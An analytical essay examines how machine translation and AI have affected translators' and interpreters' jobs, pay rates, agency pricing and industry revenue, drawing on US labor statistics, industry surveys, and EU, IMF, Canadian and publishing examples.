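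Meanwhile, the official count of interpreter and translator jobs rose 4.8% a year, from 49,650 in May 2015 to 57,140 in May 2018, according to WageDex's *Interpreters and Translators Salary*, which reproduces the Bureau's employer survey. Those years include Google's switch to neural translation. In June 2024, translators still had enough work that Michigan Public asked why in *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*. Llanos-Paredes and Frey's result is compatible with this growth if immigration and trade were raising demand faster than software was reducing it. But the 28,000 figure cannot be checked against any list of people or positions, so its accuracy depends on the comparison between cities.

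The effect on wages seems to have been smaller. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short summary of the study, reports that translators' pay dipped after Google Translate's debut and later recovered as they moved to complex work that the software could not do. Part of this recovery may come from a change in who remains, since average pay rises if the lowest-paid, most routine work disappears first, even if nobody gets a raise.

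### Demand for language skills in other jobs

Most people who use a foreign language at work have jobs other than translation, such as nursing, sales or call-center work. Llanos-Paredes and Frey examined millions of job advertisements and found that areas with heavy use of machine translation had significantly fewer ads requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. Frey calls this a "marked slowdown in demand", so much of this loss, too, is probably growth that did not happen. The declines were smaller in IT and engineering, and he suggests that technical jobs still need people who can handle complex conversations in another language.

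Occupation statistics don't show this kind of labor substitution. A clinic that drops "Spanish required" from a receptionist ad and gives the new hire a translation app still employs one receptionist. Bilingual applicants lose an advantage in getting the job, and perhaps some extra pay. Since far more people speak a second language than work as translators, this loss could affect more workers than the 28,000 missing translator jobs, though each would lose less.

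Job ads are an imperfect guide, however, because they show what employers ask for, not whom they hire. In a city where most applicants already speak Spanish, an employer may stop mentioning the language in its ads.

International evidence from before the pandemic suggests a milder effect. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, used online vacancies to track demand for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Marques (2023) described the results in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, written for Lightcast, which supplied the data. Demand did not fall significantly. The share of postings that mentioned AI skills rose from 1.4% to 3.6%, which suggests that at least a few employers wanted translators who could work with the software, as one would expect if it were a complement.

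The two studies measure different things. The OECD paper tracks total demand over time, which can hold steady even if it would have grown without machine translation. It also covers advertised vacancies, which are a poor measure of work in a trade with so many freelancers, and its data end three years before ChatGPT's release.

The American result on language skills may not carry over to Europe. The OECD found that employers in selected European countries asked for English most often in job postings, ahead of French, German and Spanish. An app can translate a clinic's leaflet more easily than it can replace the English a Polish engineer needs for daily meetings.

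Frey also writes that language barriers can hinder trade as much as tariffs do, and that small firms in Nairobi or Dhaka could use machine translation to bid for projects abroad. The gains from this trade go mostly to people other than American translators, although more trade could also create some documents that clients want a person to translate.

### Tracing the 20% fall in translators' share of employment

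In 2026 the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported that translators' share of US employment was almost 20% below its peak. The newspaper's data cover employees only, which matches the Bureau's employer survey. These are the survey's estimates for interpreters and translators, as reproduced by WageDex:

| May of year | Employees | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 58,870 | $51,830 |
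| 2020 | 56,920 | $52,330 |
| 2021 | 52,170 | $49,110 |
| 2022 | 52,160 | $53,640 |
| 2023 | 51,560 | $57,090 |
| 2024 | 53,360 | $59,440 |
| 2025 | 52,060 | $60,170 |

The share follows from dividing these numbers by total employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* gives 146,875,480 jobs in all, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 155,495,730 for May 2025:

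2019: 58,870 ÷ 146,875,480 = 40.1 per 100,000 jobs

2025: 52,060 ÷ 155,495,730 = 33.5 per 100,000 jobs

Translators' share of total employment fell by 16.5%, or 3.0% a year. About two thirds of the fall comes from the drop in the number of translators and the rest from growth in other jobs. The "almost 20%" figure is probably larger because it measures the decline from 2020. Translators' share was higher that year than in 2019 because their number fell by 3.3% between May 2019 and May 2020, while lockdowns cut total employment by more.

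ChatGPT did not cause most of the job losses in the table. Of the 6,810 jobs lost between 2019 and 2025, 6,700 were gone by May 2021, a year and a half before its release. Courts, schools and conferences closed or moved online in those two years, which must have reduced the need for interpreters. The Financial Times describes recent AI translation as going a step further than Google Translate, which had only slowed job growth. In this survey, though, the number of employees has been flat since 2021, and their share of total employment has kept falling because the rest of the economy added jobs.

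The survey measures changes over the last few years only roughly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* reports an estimate of 51,560 jobs with a relative standard error of 2.7%, so the true number could plausibly be between about 48,800 and 54,300. All the estimates since 2021 fall inside that range. Each estimate also pools six rounds of responses collected over three years. The May 2025 estimate uses responses from November 2022 onward, so it is the first based almost entirely on the period after ChatGPT's release. Even so, it would only partly reflect a sharp fall in late 2024.

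Translators' median pay rose 16.1% between 2019 and 2025, compared with a median gain of 24.5% across the 749 occupations that WageDex could compare. Translators' measured pay fell 6.2% in 2021 and then rose 9.2%, but these swings probably reflect changes in who was in the sample more than actual cuts and raises.

The Financial Times also reported that translators' typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy. This is true of mean pay, which was $66,360 for translators and $69,770 for all workers in May 2025. But a small number of very high earners pull up the overall mean. The median employed translator still earned $60,170, which was 18% more than the $50,980 median for all occupations. In 2019 the gap was about 30%.

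### Freelancers and interpreters

The number of self-employed translators and interpreters appears to have fallen while the number of employees held steady. The broader count by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which gives the 73,900 jobs and 28% self-employed share for 2025, covers both groups. In 2023 the share was 32%, as Slator reported. In rough numbers:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 25,100 | 20,700 |
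| Employees | 53,200 | 53,200 |
| Total | 78,300 | 73,900 |

On these figures, the whole loss of 4,400 jobs came from self-employment, which shrank by about 17% in two years. The percentages are rounded and come from separate editions of the Bureau's projections, so the exact number is not very reliable. The decline is consistent with the losses that the platform studies found in 2022 and 2023. According to the Financial Times, the number of new translation projects in the Online Labour Index, an Oxford Internet Institute measure of online freelance work, fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

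Llanos-Paredes and Frey used the American Community Survey, which samples households and so includes freelancers whose main job is translation. Its count of translators is broader, but it also does not measure lost hours.

Counting interpreters and translators together also hides losses among translators. Interpreters work with speech or sign language, often in hospitals, schools and courts, and software that translates documents does not directly replace them. Suppose an occupation is half translators and half interpreters. If the number of translators falls by 20% and the number of interpreters rises by 20%, the official total does not change. The Bureau expects demand for American Sign Language interpreters to grow as more deaf people use video relay services, in which an interpreter joins a call by video. That growth would offset losses among document translators in the official total.

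### The official outlook

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the occupation will grow by 2% between 2025 and 2035, to 75,400 jobs, compared with 3% for all occupations. It expects a more diverse population, globalization and military needs to raise demand. It says that AI is making translators more efficient, but that many of the jobs cannot be fully automated because computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases.

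The standard in that argument is higher than many buyers require. A client who needs a product manual in Czech will accept a machine translation if it is good enough for the price. The Financial Times reported that more companies are dropping human correction altogether because they are satisfied with the software's output.

The Bureau's earlier projection was much too optimistic. Slator reported at the time that the Bureau expected the occupation to grow by 18%, from 68,200 jobs in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026. By 2025 it had grown by about 8%, and the new projection for 2035 is almost 5,000 jobs lower than the old one for 2026. The Bureau's previous projections started from 75,300 jobs in 2024, so the occupation lost about 1,400 jobs in one year, nearly as many as the Bureau now expects it to gain over ten years.

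The projected growth also depends on employers continuing to replace people who leave. The Bureau expects about 6,000 openings a year, down from 6,900 in the previous edition. Only 150 of them come from growth, and the rest replace translators and interpreters who retire or change occupations. If employers left about one in 40 of these replacement openings unfilled, the occupation would not grow.

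## Translation companies and the rates they pay

Employment counts don't measure pay rates. Many freelance translators' rates depend on a translation company, or agency, which charges the client one price and pays the translator a lower one.

### From the client to the freelancer

Suppose an agency charges a client 15 cents a word, pays a freelancer 10 cents and keeps 5 cents for project management, software, checking and profit. These numbers are invented, but the agency's one-third share is close to the gross margin for interpreting reported by Nimdzi (2026), a research firm that ranks the 100 largest language companies. The client then asks for a 40% discount because AI can do part of the work, lowering the price to 9 cents. If the agency and the freelancer both accept 40% less, the freelancer gets 6 cents. If the agency still needs its 5 cents, the freelancer gets 4 cents, 60% less than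 before.

Nimdzi reports that clients sometimes expect AI to cut prices by up to 75%. When it asked language companies how they would cope with inflation and economic pressure, 57.4% said they would use more machine translation and 25.9% said they would ask their suppliers, who include freelancers, to lower their rates. Since 2023, the companies have become less hopeful each year about raising their own prices and more willing to cut them. These answers show that rates are falling, but not by how much.

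About half of the translation companies Nimdzi surveyed were budgeting for lower revenue from clients who now use AI themselves. Nimdzi adds that many clients who tried raw AI output came back after embarrassing errors, but it doesn't give a number, and it sells advice to translation companies, which have an interest in the claim being true.

### How post-editing works

Almost every British language company now uses AI, according to ATC (2026), the UK trade association, though to very different degrees. At an agency that has built its work around machine drafts, a job typically runs like this:

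1. Software compares the text with a translation memory, a store of the client's earlier translations, and reuses the sentences that match. Agencies were paying translators less for matching sentences long before neural machine translation.
2. A translation engine or a large language model drafts the rest. Other models may then insert the client's preferred terms, apply its style guide and check the formatting.
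3. Quality-estimation software scores each sentence for likely errors, without a human translation to compare it with. The agency sets a threshold, and sentences that score above it may go to the client with a quick look or none.
4. A post-editor corrects the remaining sentences against the original. A light edit fixes errors of meaning, while a full edit aims for text as good as a human translation.
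5. The agency pays for the correction, usually at a discount to the translator's ordinary per-word rate.

The agency pays a lower rate for post-editing on the assumption that the translator will work faster. In the Belgian survey, the median post-editing rate is 44% below the median translation rate, so a post-editor has to work 1.8 times as fast to earn the same per hour.

It is not clear that most can. Guo (2025), in *翻訳業 2025O社*, an interview report on one Japanese translation business, explains why post-editing can be slow. A post-editor still has to understand the original, which is the hardest part of translating, and then compare it with the machine's version. Guo puts this at twice the load of translating. Some drafts from poor engines had to be completely rewritten. By contrast, Guo credits translation memories and similar tools with cutting the labor to about 70% of its former level.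 This is one firm's account, and a post-editor may finish sooner than a translator but find the work more tiring. Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas, in *Artificial intelligence, automation and the language industry*, also conclude that the best way for translators to work with machine output is not entirely clear.

Quality estimation can cut a post-editor's hourly pay even if the rate per word stays the same. In a hypothetical 10,000-word job at 6 cents a word, the draft is good for 3,000 words, which the post-editor checks at 1,500 words an hour. The other 7,000 are difficult, and she manages 500 an hour. She earns $37.50 an hour for the whole job, but $30 an hour if quality estimation removes the good words and she is paid only for the rest.

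| | Words paid for | Hours | Pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She checks everything | 10,000 | 16 | $600 | $37.50 |
| Software passes the easy sentences | 7,000 | 14 | $420 | $30.00 |

The easy sentences had made up for the hard ones, so once quality estimation software removes the easy ones, the translator needs 7.5 cents a word to earn what she did before. An agency that adds the software but keeps the old discount is in effect cutting her rate again.

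Hourly pay would avoid this problem, and agencies are moving toward it. More than three quarters of the companies in Nimdzi's survey want to change at least some of their pricing. In 2025, 56.5% introduced hourly rates, the most common new model, and 50% introduced fixed project prices. Many clients' purchasing departments still ask for a price per word because it makes suppliers easy to compare.

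An hourly rate moves the risk of a bad draft from the translator to the payer, who also gets the savings when the software improves. At $40 an hour, a 14-hour job pays $560. If better drafts cut the job to 7 hours, it pays $280, and the translator needs twice as many jobs to earn the same.

Post-editing may be a temporary stage. In Nimdzi's survey, 81.1% of companies offer it, second only to translation and localization. Demand for it grew more than for any other service in 2024 but fell in 2025. However, about four in ten companies also said that generative AI had increased demand for post-editing. One possible explanation is that some clients are still switching from human translation to post-editing, while others, like the companies in the Financial Times' report, have stopped paying for correction altogether.

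### Industry revenue

Slator's *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market* puts the market at $30.85 billion in 2025, down 2.7% from the $31.70 billion that Slator (2025) had published a year earlier. Traditional service companies' revenue fell by 5.1%, while language-technology platforms' revenue rose by nearly 20%.

If these two groups make up the whole market, the growth rates reveal their sizes. Let *x* be the platforms' share of the $31.70 billion:

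0.20x − 0.051(1 − x) = −0.027, so x ≈ 0.096

The platforms grew from about $3.0 billion to $3.6 billion, while traditional companies lost about $1.5 billion of their $28.7 billion. The platforms' gain equaled about 40% of that loss, so the market as Slator measures it shrank by about $0.9 billion. Clients may have saved that money, brought the work in-house or used a general chatbot, whose subscription fee isn't recorded as spending on translation.

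Slator's older totals are not comparable with its newer ones, because its 2025 report widened the definition of the market, which now covers multilingual content generation and accessibility services as well as translation, dubbing and subtitling. Slator's *How Big Is the Translation Industry* gives a total of $27.03 billion for 2023. Comparing that with $30.85 billion for 2025 suggests 14% growth in two years, but the market shrank by 3.07% in 2023 under the old definition and by 2.7% in 2025 under the new one.

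Nimdzi's total for 2025 is more than twice as large, at $72.6 billion, and it rose by 1.2%. Part of the difference comes from double counting. In the invented example above, the client spends 15 cents a word, but Nimdzi counts 25 by adding the agency's 15 cents to the freelancer's 10. The total also includes translation that organizations do with their own staff. For these reasons, Nimdzi advises companies to treat only 60% of it, about $43.6 billion, as business they could win.

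The 1.2% growth could easily be a decline after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. Nimdzi does not adjust for inflation, and it notes that the weak dollar raised the dollar value of revenue earned in other currencies. Europe accounts for 35.1% of demand. If European currencies were on average 4% stronger against the dollar than the year before, conversion alone would add 1.4% to the total (0.351 × 4%), more than the reported growth. Nimdzi had earlier forecast $75.7 billion for 2025, a rise of 5.6%, according to LocReport's *2026 Annual Global Market Report* (2026). Nimdzi now expects growth of about 1% a year or less until 2030.

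AI is only one of the causes. Revenue at the companies that Nimdzi ranks from 51st to 100th fell by 4.3% in 2025, the first fall for any size group since Nimdzi began reporting them in 2021. Nimdzi attributes the fall largely to these companies' reliance on public-sector contracts when the US and Canadian governments were freezing budgets and US policy was turning toward English only. Some lost up to a quarter of their revenue. Tariffs and the exchange rate also hurt companies that sell to American clients from abroad. In Nimdzi's survey, companies ranked the loss of demand to technology third among their business challenges, up from eighth a year earlier.

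Slator's ranking of individual companies nevertheless shows strong growth. LocReport's *The 2026 Slator Index* (2026) reports that the participating companies' combined revenue rose 8.2%, to $10.3 billion. These companies account for a third of the market as Slator measures it, but they are not a random sample of it. The ranking also counts revenue gained through acquisitions as growth.

Suppose Agency A has revenue of $100 million and takes part in the index, and Agency B has $20 million and does not. Both lose 5% of their business in a year, so clients spend $114 million instead of $120 million. If A buys B at the start of the year, A reports $114 million, or 14% growth.

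CETRA (2026), an agency in the ranking, reports that most growth went to large companies that had acquired others. According to LocReport, more than half of the growth went to "super agencies", which Slator (2025) defines as independent companies with revenue above $200 million. LocReport also reports that revenue fell at 22.9% of all firms and 57% of smaller ones. Both figures can be right only if smaller firms were at most about 40% of the participants.

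One takeover can noticeably affect the index. Propio, an American interpreting company, increased its revenue by $234.5 million, or 70.6%, in 2025 after buying a competitor that Nimdzi had ranked 19th in the world. The index rose by about $780 million, so if Propio took part, it accounts for 30% of the rise.

Agencies can also grow by selling something other than translation. The largest, TransPerfect, increased its revenue by 7% to $1.32 billion in 2025, but traditional language services made up less than half of the total for the first time, according to Slator's *TransPerfect Posts 7% Growth in 2025*. The rest came from businesses such as legal services, clinical-trial software and call centers. Interpreting brings in a third of revenue among Nimdzi's top 100.

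Several large agencies also sell data for training AI, and recruit from their existing pools of freelancers to collect, label and check it. Slator's *Data-for-Ai as a Growth Opportunity for Language Solutions Integrators* (2026) puts this market at about $9.3 billion in 2026. The work is new income for some translators, although Nimdzi reports that buyers increasingly want expert reviewers, up to PhD level, rather than cheap data gathering.

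### What translators report

Company revenue is therefore a poor guide to what freelancers earn, and the alternative is to ask them. According to the European Commission's *Language industry* page, trade associations have run the European Language Industry Survey every year since 2013, now with universities, a translators' federation and a Commission expert group.

Most freelancers were worried about prices before ChatGPT was released. Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* (2022) found that 77% were concerned about price pressure. Freelancers got about 45% of their work from direct clients, so more than half presumably came through agencies. About a quarter expected the direct share to grow, and 9% expected it to shrink.

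By the 2025 edition, about 42% of independent translators relied on post-editing as a core activity, according to *Most Profitable Languages for Translators in 2026*, a blog post by the translation agency BeTranslated. Among language companies, 54% expected further price pressure and 39% reported outsourcing less. The last figure matters most for freelancers, because they do the outsourced work, but it doesn't measure how much companies cut their orders.

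Anyone in the field can choose to answer the survey. According to the European Commission's *Final week to contribute to the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026* (2025), the 2026 edition was open online until 31 January to language professionals, companies, students and trainers. People with a grievance may be keener to respond, which would make conditions look worse than they are, but people who have left the profession are unlikely to respond at all, which would make conditions look better.

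Leaving out translators who have quit can bias a survey substantially. If 100 of 1,000 translators quit and the other 900 go from 100 jobs a year each to 90, a survey of working translators would find a 10% fall in jobs per translator, but the total would have fallen 19%, from 100,000 jobs to 81,000. Surveying more working translators would not correct this.

There are signs that translators are leaving the profession. In a snap poll by CIOL, the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists, 42% of respondents were pessimistic about the year ahead. This was the most common answer, though most respondents were optimistic or neutral. The pessimists wrote about falling volumes and lower rates for post-editing, and one translator with 28 years' experience expected to quit during the year. The poll has the same weakness as the European survey, and one person's plan does not show how many translators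 are leaving.

Translators and company leaders have told Nimdzi that many translators leave by choice because they find correcting AI output mind-numbing. Nimdzi contrasts this with reports of AI forcing people out, but the difference may be smaller than it sounds. If a translator's clients now offer only post-editing at half the rate and she retrains as a teacher, she has left voluntarily, but AI has still taken over the work she used to do.

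### China's 6.87 million translators

The Translators Association of China released its latest industry report in April 2026. *更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”* (Yu and Li, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, puts the industry's 2025 output at 70.12 billion yuan, or about $10 billion, and the number of practitioners at 6.867 million.

Dividing one by the other gives about 10,200 yuan per person, or roughly $1,400 a year. That is too little to live on in a Chinese city, so the count must include many people who translate occasionally or as a small part of another job. The association has only about 14,000 individual members (Fan 2026, *Translators Association of China holds annual conference 2026*). A headcount this broad would barely fall if translators lost work.

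In 2025, Chinese companies delivered more than 66% of their projects by machine translation, with or without post-editing. Yu and Li report that revenue from these projects grew much faster than revenue from fully human translation. But technical services, which include machine translation and post-editing, are not yet the industry's largest source of income. If they account for most projects but not most of the revenue, the typical machine-assisted project must bring in much less than a human one.

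Most Chinese clients have tried AI translation, and they now combine their own staff and AI tools with outside help when they need it. They are more eager than translation companies to see AI replace people completely, and Yu and Li expect this difference to cause disputes over price and quality. The number of companies whose main business is AI translation grew 41% in a year, from 1,545 to 2,183. Agencies are looking for mid-level and senior translators, while AI has clearly been replacing people in junior posts.

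Zhang (2026), in *Translate and transform*, reports that the main overseas platforms for Chinese web novels now translate tens of millions of characters a day with AI. Assuming a translator handles 3,000 characters per working day, ten million characters a day would take more than 3,000 translators. Publishers would probably never have paid that many people to translate serial fiction, so most of this volume is probably new output rather than labor substitution.

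### Staff numbers and freelancers' pay

Nimdzi estimates that staffing at language companies fell by less than 5% during 2025, although some companies cut their in-house translators and project managers by 20% to 25%. It also reports that AI has tripled productivity. If that were true of all staff and the amount of work stayed the same, companies would need only a third of their people. Staffing has fallen far less than that, even though companies report falling orders, so the tripling must apply to a small part of the work.

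Nimdzi reports that revenue per employee at the top 100 companies rose by 73.6%, to about $415,000, an increase it calls astonishing. Combined revenue was almost flat, so an increase of that size at the same companies would mean they had cut more than 40% of their staff. Nimdzi attributes part of the rise to newcomers in the ranking, but they probably explain most of it.

An invented set of agency accounts shows how staff numbers can hold steady while freelancers lose income:

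| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from clients | 100 | 95 | −5% |
| Payments to freelancers | 50 | 44 | −12% |
| Staff | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| Software and other costs | 15 | 17 | +13% |
| Profit | 5 | 4 | −20% |

An agency can offer freelancers a lower rate with its next order. Its revenue changes more slowly, as contracts come up for renewal. Dismissing staff takes longest and costs most, and the agency still needs people to run the jobs. A 5% fall in revenue, about what Slator found for traditional companies, could therefore accompany a much larger fall in what freelancers receive. The size of that fall is uncertain because no source here tracks the rates agencies have paid the same translators over time.

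Despite the cuts, 27.6% of the companies in Nimdzi's survey report a shortage of linguists. A shortage normally raises pay, and Nimdzi finds that pay is rising for experienced specialists who check difficult texts or manage AI workflows, while rates for basic post-editing are falling. This fits the task model when a machine takes over the easy work. But beginners used to become experts by doing that work, so if agencies no longer pay for it, they may run short of experienced translators even while total demand for translators is falling.

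## Translators in public institutions and publishing, and interpreters

Like agencies, public institutions with their own translation departments can cut orders to freelancers long before they dismiss staff. In January 2026 CNN reported that Timothy McKeon, an Irish-language translator who had worked steadily for European Union institutions, lost about 70% of his income when that work dried up. Most of the work clients still offered him was correcting machine translations, which he refused on principle because the corrections help train the software.

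His loss therefore includes some income he chose to give up, as many translators do. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in France in which 57% of respondents turned down post-editing because they found it dull or badly paid.

### Irish translation in the European Union

The EU now translates far more into Irish than it did a few years ago. It limited Irish translation from 2007 until the end of 2021 because it lacked qualified translators. According to European Movement Ireland, the institutions translated 1.1% of their documents into Irish in 2020, and all legislation from 2022 onward. The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) shows that its translation department produced at least 88,000 pages in each official language, including Irish, in 2024.

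Freelancers can lose EU work even as its volume grows, for example when the institutions hire their own staff. DCU Language Services' *Full Official and Working Status for Irish Language in the European Union* put the EU's Irish-language staff at over 170 and projected about 200 translators during 2022, though more than half of the staff at the time had temporary contracts. In January 2026, a European Commission vacancy list still included Irish linguist posts at the Commission and the Council. The Commission also outsources through tenders, in which individuals can bid only jointly with others, so a freelancer's income can depend on whether a partner or agency wins the next contract.

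Machine translation is the remaining explanation. The European Commission trains its own system, eTranslation, on translations that EU institutions have stored over some 30 years, so its Irish should be best in EU documents. This may weaken the protection that Irish translators would otherwise have, since machine translation usually performs worse in languages with little text to learn from. One man's account cannot show how much each cause contributed.

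The Commission outsources whatever exceeds its in-house capacity. Suppose it needs 100 pages, and its staff translate 70 and contractors 30. If software makes the staff 10% faster, they translate 77 pages and contractors get 23, a fall of 23%. A small gain in the office becomes a large loss for freelancers. The same arithmetic works in reverse when staff numbers fall or demand rises, and that is what happened in 2025, as a comparison with the European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026) shows:

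| European Commission translation department | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,944 | 1,895 | −2.5% |
| Pages translated | 2.34 million | 2.50 million | +6.6% |
| Pages translated in-house | 1.64 million (70%) | 1.60 million (64%) | −2.5% |
| Pages outsourced | 0.70 million (30%) | 0.90 million (36%) | +28% |
| Raw eTranslation pages | 764 million | 890 million | +16% |

Contractors as a group received about a quarter more pages, though the increase could be from 24% to 32% because the Commission rounds the shares. The figures cover all languages, so outsourcing into Irish may have fallen while the total rose. They also don't show what contractors earned per page.

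The Commission's staff translated about 844 pages each in both years. If eTranslation made them faster in 2025, they may have spent the time saved on checking contractors' work or on editing, which rose from 34,281 pages to 48,974. The Commission lets its translators use machine output but doesn't require it.

Nearly all of the 890 million machine-translated pages must be new demand, because they are more than 350 times what the department translates and no institution would have paid people to translate that many. EU staff and outside users mostly need the gist of a document.

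Staff numbers have declined slowly over the longer term. *Machine Translation at the European Commission* (Pilos, 2010) lists 1,750 linguists and 600 support staff. That total of 2,350 had fallen by 19% by 2025, or 1.4% a year, while output rose from 1.8 million pages in 2008 to 2.5 million. Politico Europe (2023) reported a 17% fall over the previous decade and attributed it to machine translation, but EU institutions had also agreed in 2013 to cut their staff by 5% over five years, and outsourcing lets a department produce more with fewer employees. Still, a smaller department could hardly have kept up with a growing workload without better tools.

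The institutions are now short of some translators. At a careers event in Dublin in October 2026, the European Parliament's translation service urged Irish students to apply. The University Times' *Europe Needs Your Talent* (2026) reports that Ireland has had more native English speakers than any other member state since Brexit, which makes it the obvious place to recruit translators into English. The Irish Times' *‘The focus is finding people from Ireland’* (2026) predicts that recruitment will be difficult, because Ireland has the lowest proportion of secondary students taking two or more foreign languages. An unemployed translator into Irish cannot easily fill an English post, because these posts normally go to people whose main language is English.

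Some of the demand is temporary. Before Ireland took over the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in July 2026, its government advertised for English-to-Irish translators in the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Irish Translator (Temporary)*. The posts would end with the six-month term or soon after.

### The International Monetary Fund and Canada's Translation Bureau

Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund, said in January 2026 that the Fund had gone from 200 translators and interpreters to 50 because of greater use of technology. This is among the largest cuts that any employer has attributed to language software.

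A 75% cut works out to a fall of 37% a year if it took three years, or 13% a year if it took ten. If the cut began well before 2022, most of it would have come from older machine translation, retirements and outsourcing.

The count may also leave out people who still do the work. *Chief Interpreter*, a Fund vacancy notice on UNtalent, describes staff interpreters who also translate and a head of service who builds up rosters of freelancers. If the Fund replaced some employees with freelancers, its need for human work fell by less than 75%. Budget pressure is another possible cause. The IMF's *FY2027-FY2029 Medium-Term Budget* (2026) describes "difficult trade-offs within a real flat budget", meaning one that rises only with inflation. Such a budget does not force a department to shrink by three quarters, but it gives managers a reason to cut where software offers an alternative. A Fund vacancy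 on the job board Impactpool is for someone to oversee its use of large language models, machine translation and speech recognition, so the Fund clearly intends to rely on them.

In an interview that the World Economic Forum (2026) published the same month, Georgieva said that the fear of AI shrinking total employment "so far is not proven by data". This is consistent with the loss of 150 posts in one department, because that number is far too small to appear in global employment figures and the Fund may have used the money to hire other people.

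Canada's federal Translation Bureau, a major employer of the country's translators, plans to cut its workforce by 25% by 2030, according to Bowker and Rodrigues. Over five years that would be 5.6% a year, four times the Commission's long-run rate. Canada, like the EU, must publish in more than one official language, so a legal duty to translate does not by itself protect translators' jobs. A smaller staff correcting machine drafts can still produce the reliable French text the law requires.

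### Quebec's certified translators

Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed Quebec's professional association of translators in November and December 2025. Of about 2,750 members, 175 completed the questionnaire, and others answered part of it. Most translate from English into French, a pair that AI handles relatively well. The survey asked whether AI was making them think of leaving the profession, and of the 197 who answered, 52.8% said no, 29.4% said yes and 17.8% were undecided.

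This market has held up for some translators, but hardly for the profession as a whole. Respondents commonly reported that they had lost work to AI tools and that clients insisted on using these tools. Most also reported a shift from translating toward post-editing. Clients sometimes came back after a bad experience with AI, but many respondents were unsure whether this had happened to them, so the responses only weakly support the agencies' claim that clients return.

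In the survey, 44% of respondents were ambivalent about AI in the profession, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative. Nearly half had more than 20 years of experience and only 2.2% had two years or less, so the answers come largely from people who already have clients, a credential and a reputation. The survey did not include anyone who had already given up translation and left the association.

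Bowker and Rodrigues worry that many respondents are generalists, because AI keeps improving at general texts. A translator of employment contracts who also takes on newsletters and staff notices may lose that general work first, along with the income it provided between contract translations.

### Books

Book translators work for publishers under contracts that usually cover one title. In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members about generative AI. Of the translators who responded, 36% said they had lost work because of it, and 43% said it had reduced their income. At least 7% therefore earned less without losing work, presumably because their rates fell or clients offered them lower-paid work.

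The survey is weaker evidence than its frequent citation suggests. It drew 787 responses from about 12,500 members, or 6%, and only some of those came from translators. If 100 translators answered, the margin of error on the 36% would be about nine percentage points even in a random sample, and members who had lost work had more reason to reply. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, and translators rarely learn why a publisher has stopped offering them work. Members' work also extends beyond literary translation, since many people who translate novels live partly on commercial work, which AI reached first.

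Since then, some publishers have used machine translation for books that would not otherwise have had a translator. The Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced a trial in November 2024 covering fewer than ten commercial fiction titles whose English rights it did not expect to sell. A year later Amazon introduced Kindle Translate, which lets self-published authors produce editions in another language without hiring anyone.

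Publishers started there because a cheaper translation needs fewer sales to cover its cost. Suppose a translator charges £100 per thousand words for an 80,000-word novel, and the publisher makes £2 on each copy before that cost. The publisher must sell 4,000 copies to recover the £8,000 fee. If a machine draft and an editor cost £2,000, it needs to sell only 1,000. Novels likely to sell between 1,000 and 4,000 copies now become worth publishing, and translating them displaces nobody. Translators are at risk of losing work on books that would have sold more than 4,000 copies anyway, because the publisher could save £6,000 by switching to a machine draft and an editor.

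In December 2025, French translators' associations protested that the French arm of Harlequin, the romance publisher, was replacing human translators with an agency that uses machine translation and hires people to correct it. HarperCollins France, which owns the publisher, confirmed that it was testing the method and pointed to falling sales of Harlequin's series. This seems to be labor substitution, since translators had been doing the work for years, but the weak sales gave the company a reason to cut costs with or without AI.

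Romance series are short, formulaic and numerous. A bad translation is a greater risk for a literary novel, because the risk is spread over fewer words and reviewers, prize juries and the author may all notice. Bowker and Rodrigues report that the 2026 European industry survey found an uptick in entertainment, arts and culture. That category includes games and subtitles, so the uptick does not show that novels are safe, but creative work as a whole is not declining as general business translation is.

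### Interpreters

Interpreters translate speech while people wait. In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses for the interpreter. In simultaneous interpreting, which is common at large conferences, the interpreter talks over the speaker with a delay of a few seconds. Neither leaves time for a person to correct a machine's draft, as a translation agency can before a client prints a manual. A patient may act on a mistranslated dose as soon as she hears it, and usually nobody in the room speaks both languages well enough to notice the error.

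Errors in speech translation can also accumulate. A conventional system recognizes the words, translates the text and speaks the result. If each step handles 95% of sentences correctly and the errors are independent, about 86% come through intact (0.95³). Newer models do all three steps at once, which removes some of these errors, but they still have to cope with accents, interruptions and people talking over each other. When the speaker's language puts the verb last, as German often does, any system also has to wait for the verb or guess it.

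Legal requirements are a further obstacle to substitution. An EU directive from 2010 gives criminal suspects the right to interpretation good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and since 1978 US federal courts have had to use certified interpreters where they are reasonably available. A US health rule issued in 2024 required hospitals that take federal money to provide qualified interpreters for patients who need them. It also required a qualified person to check machine translations of critical documents.

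Liability might lead an institution to keep paying for an interpreter even without such a rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that an interpreter costs a hospital $80 for an appointment and a serious mistranslation would cost it $200,000. If an app makes such a mistake once in 1,000 appointments, its expected cost is $200 per appointment, so the interpreter is cheaper. At one mistake in 10,000, the expected cost is $20 and the app is cheaper. The two cost the same at one in 2,500. Human interpreters make serious mistakes too, which lowers the standard the app has to meet. In this example, demand for interpreters could hold for years and then fall quickly when the app's reliability passes a threshold, which would differ from one client to the next.

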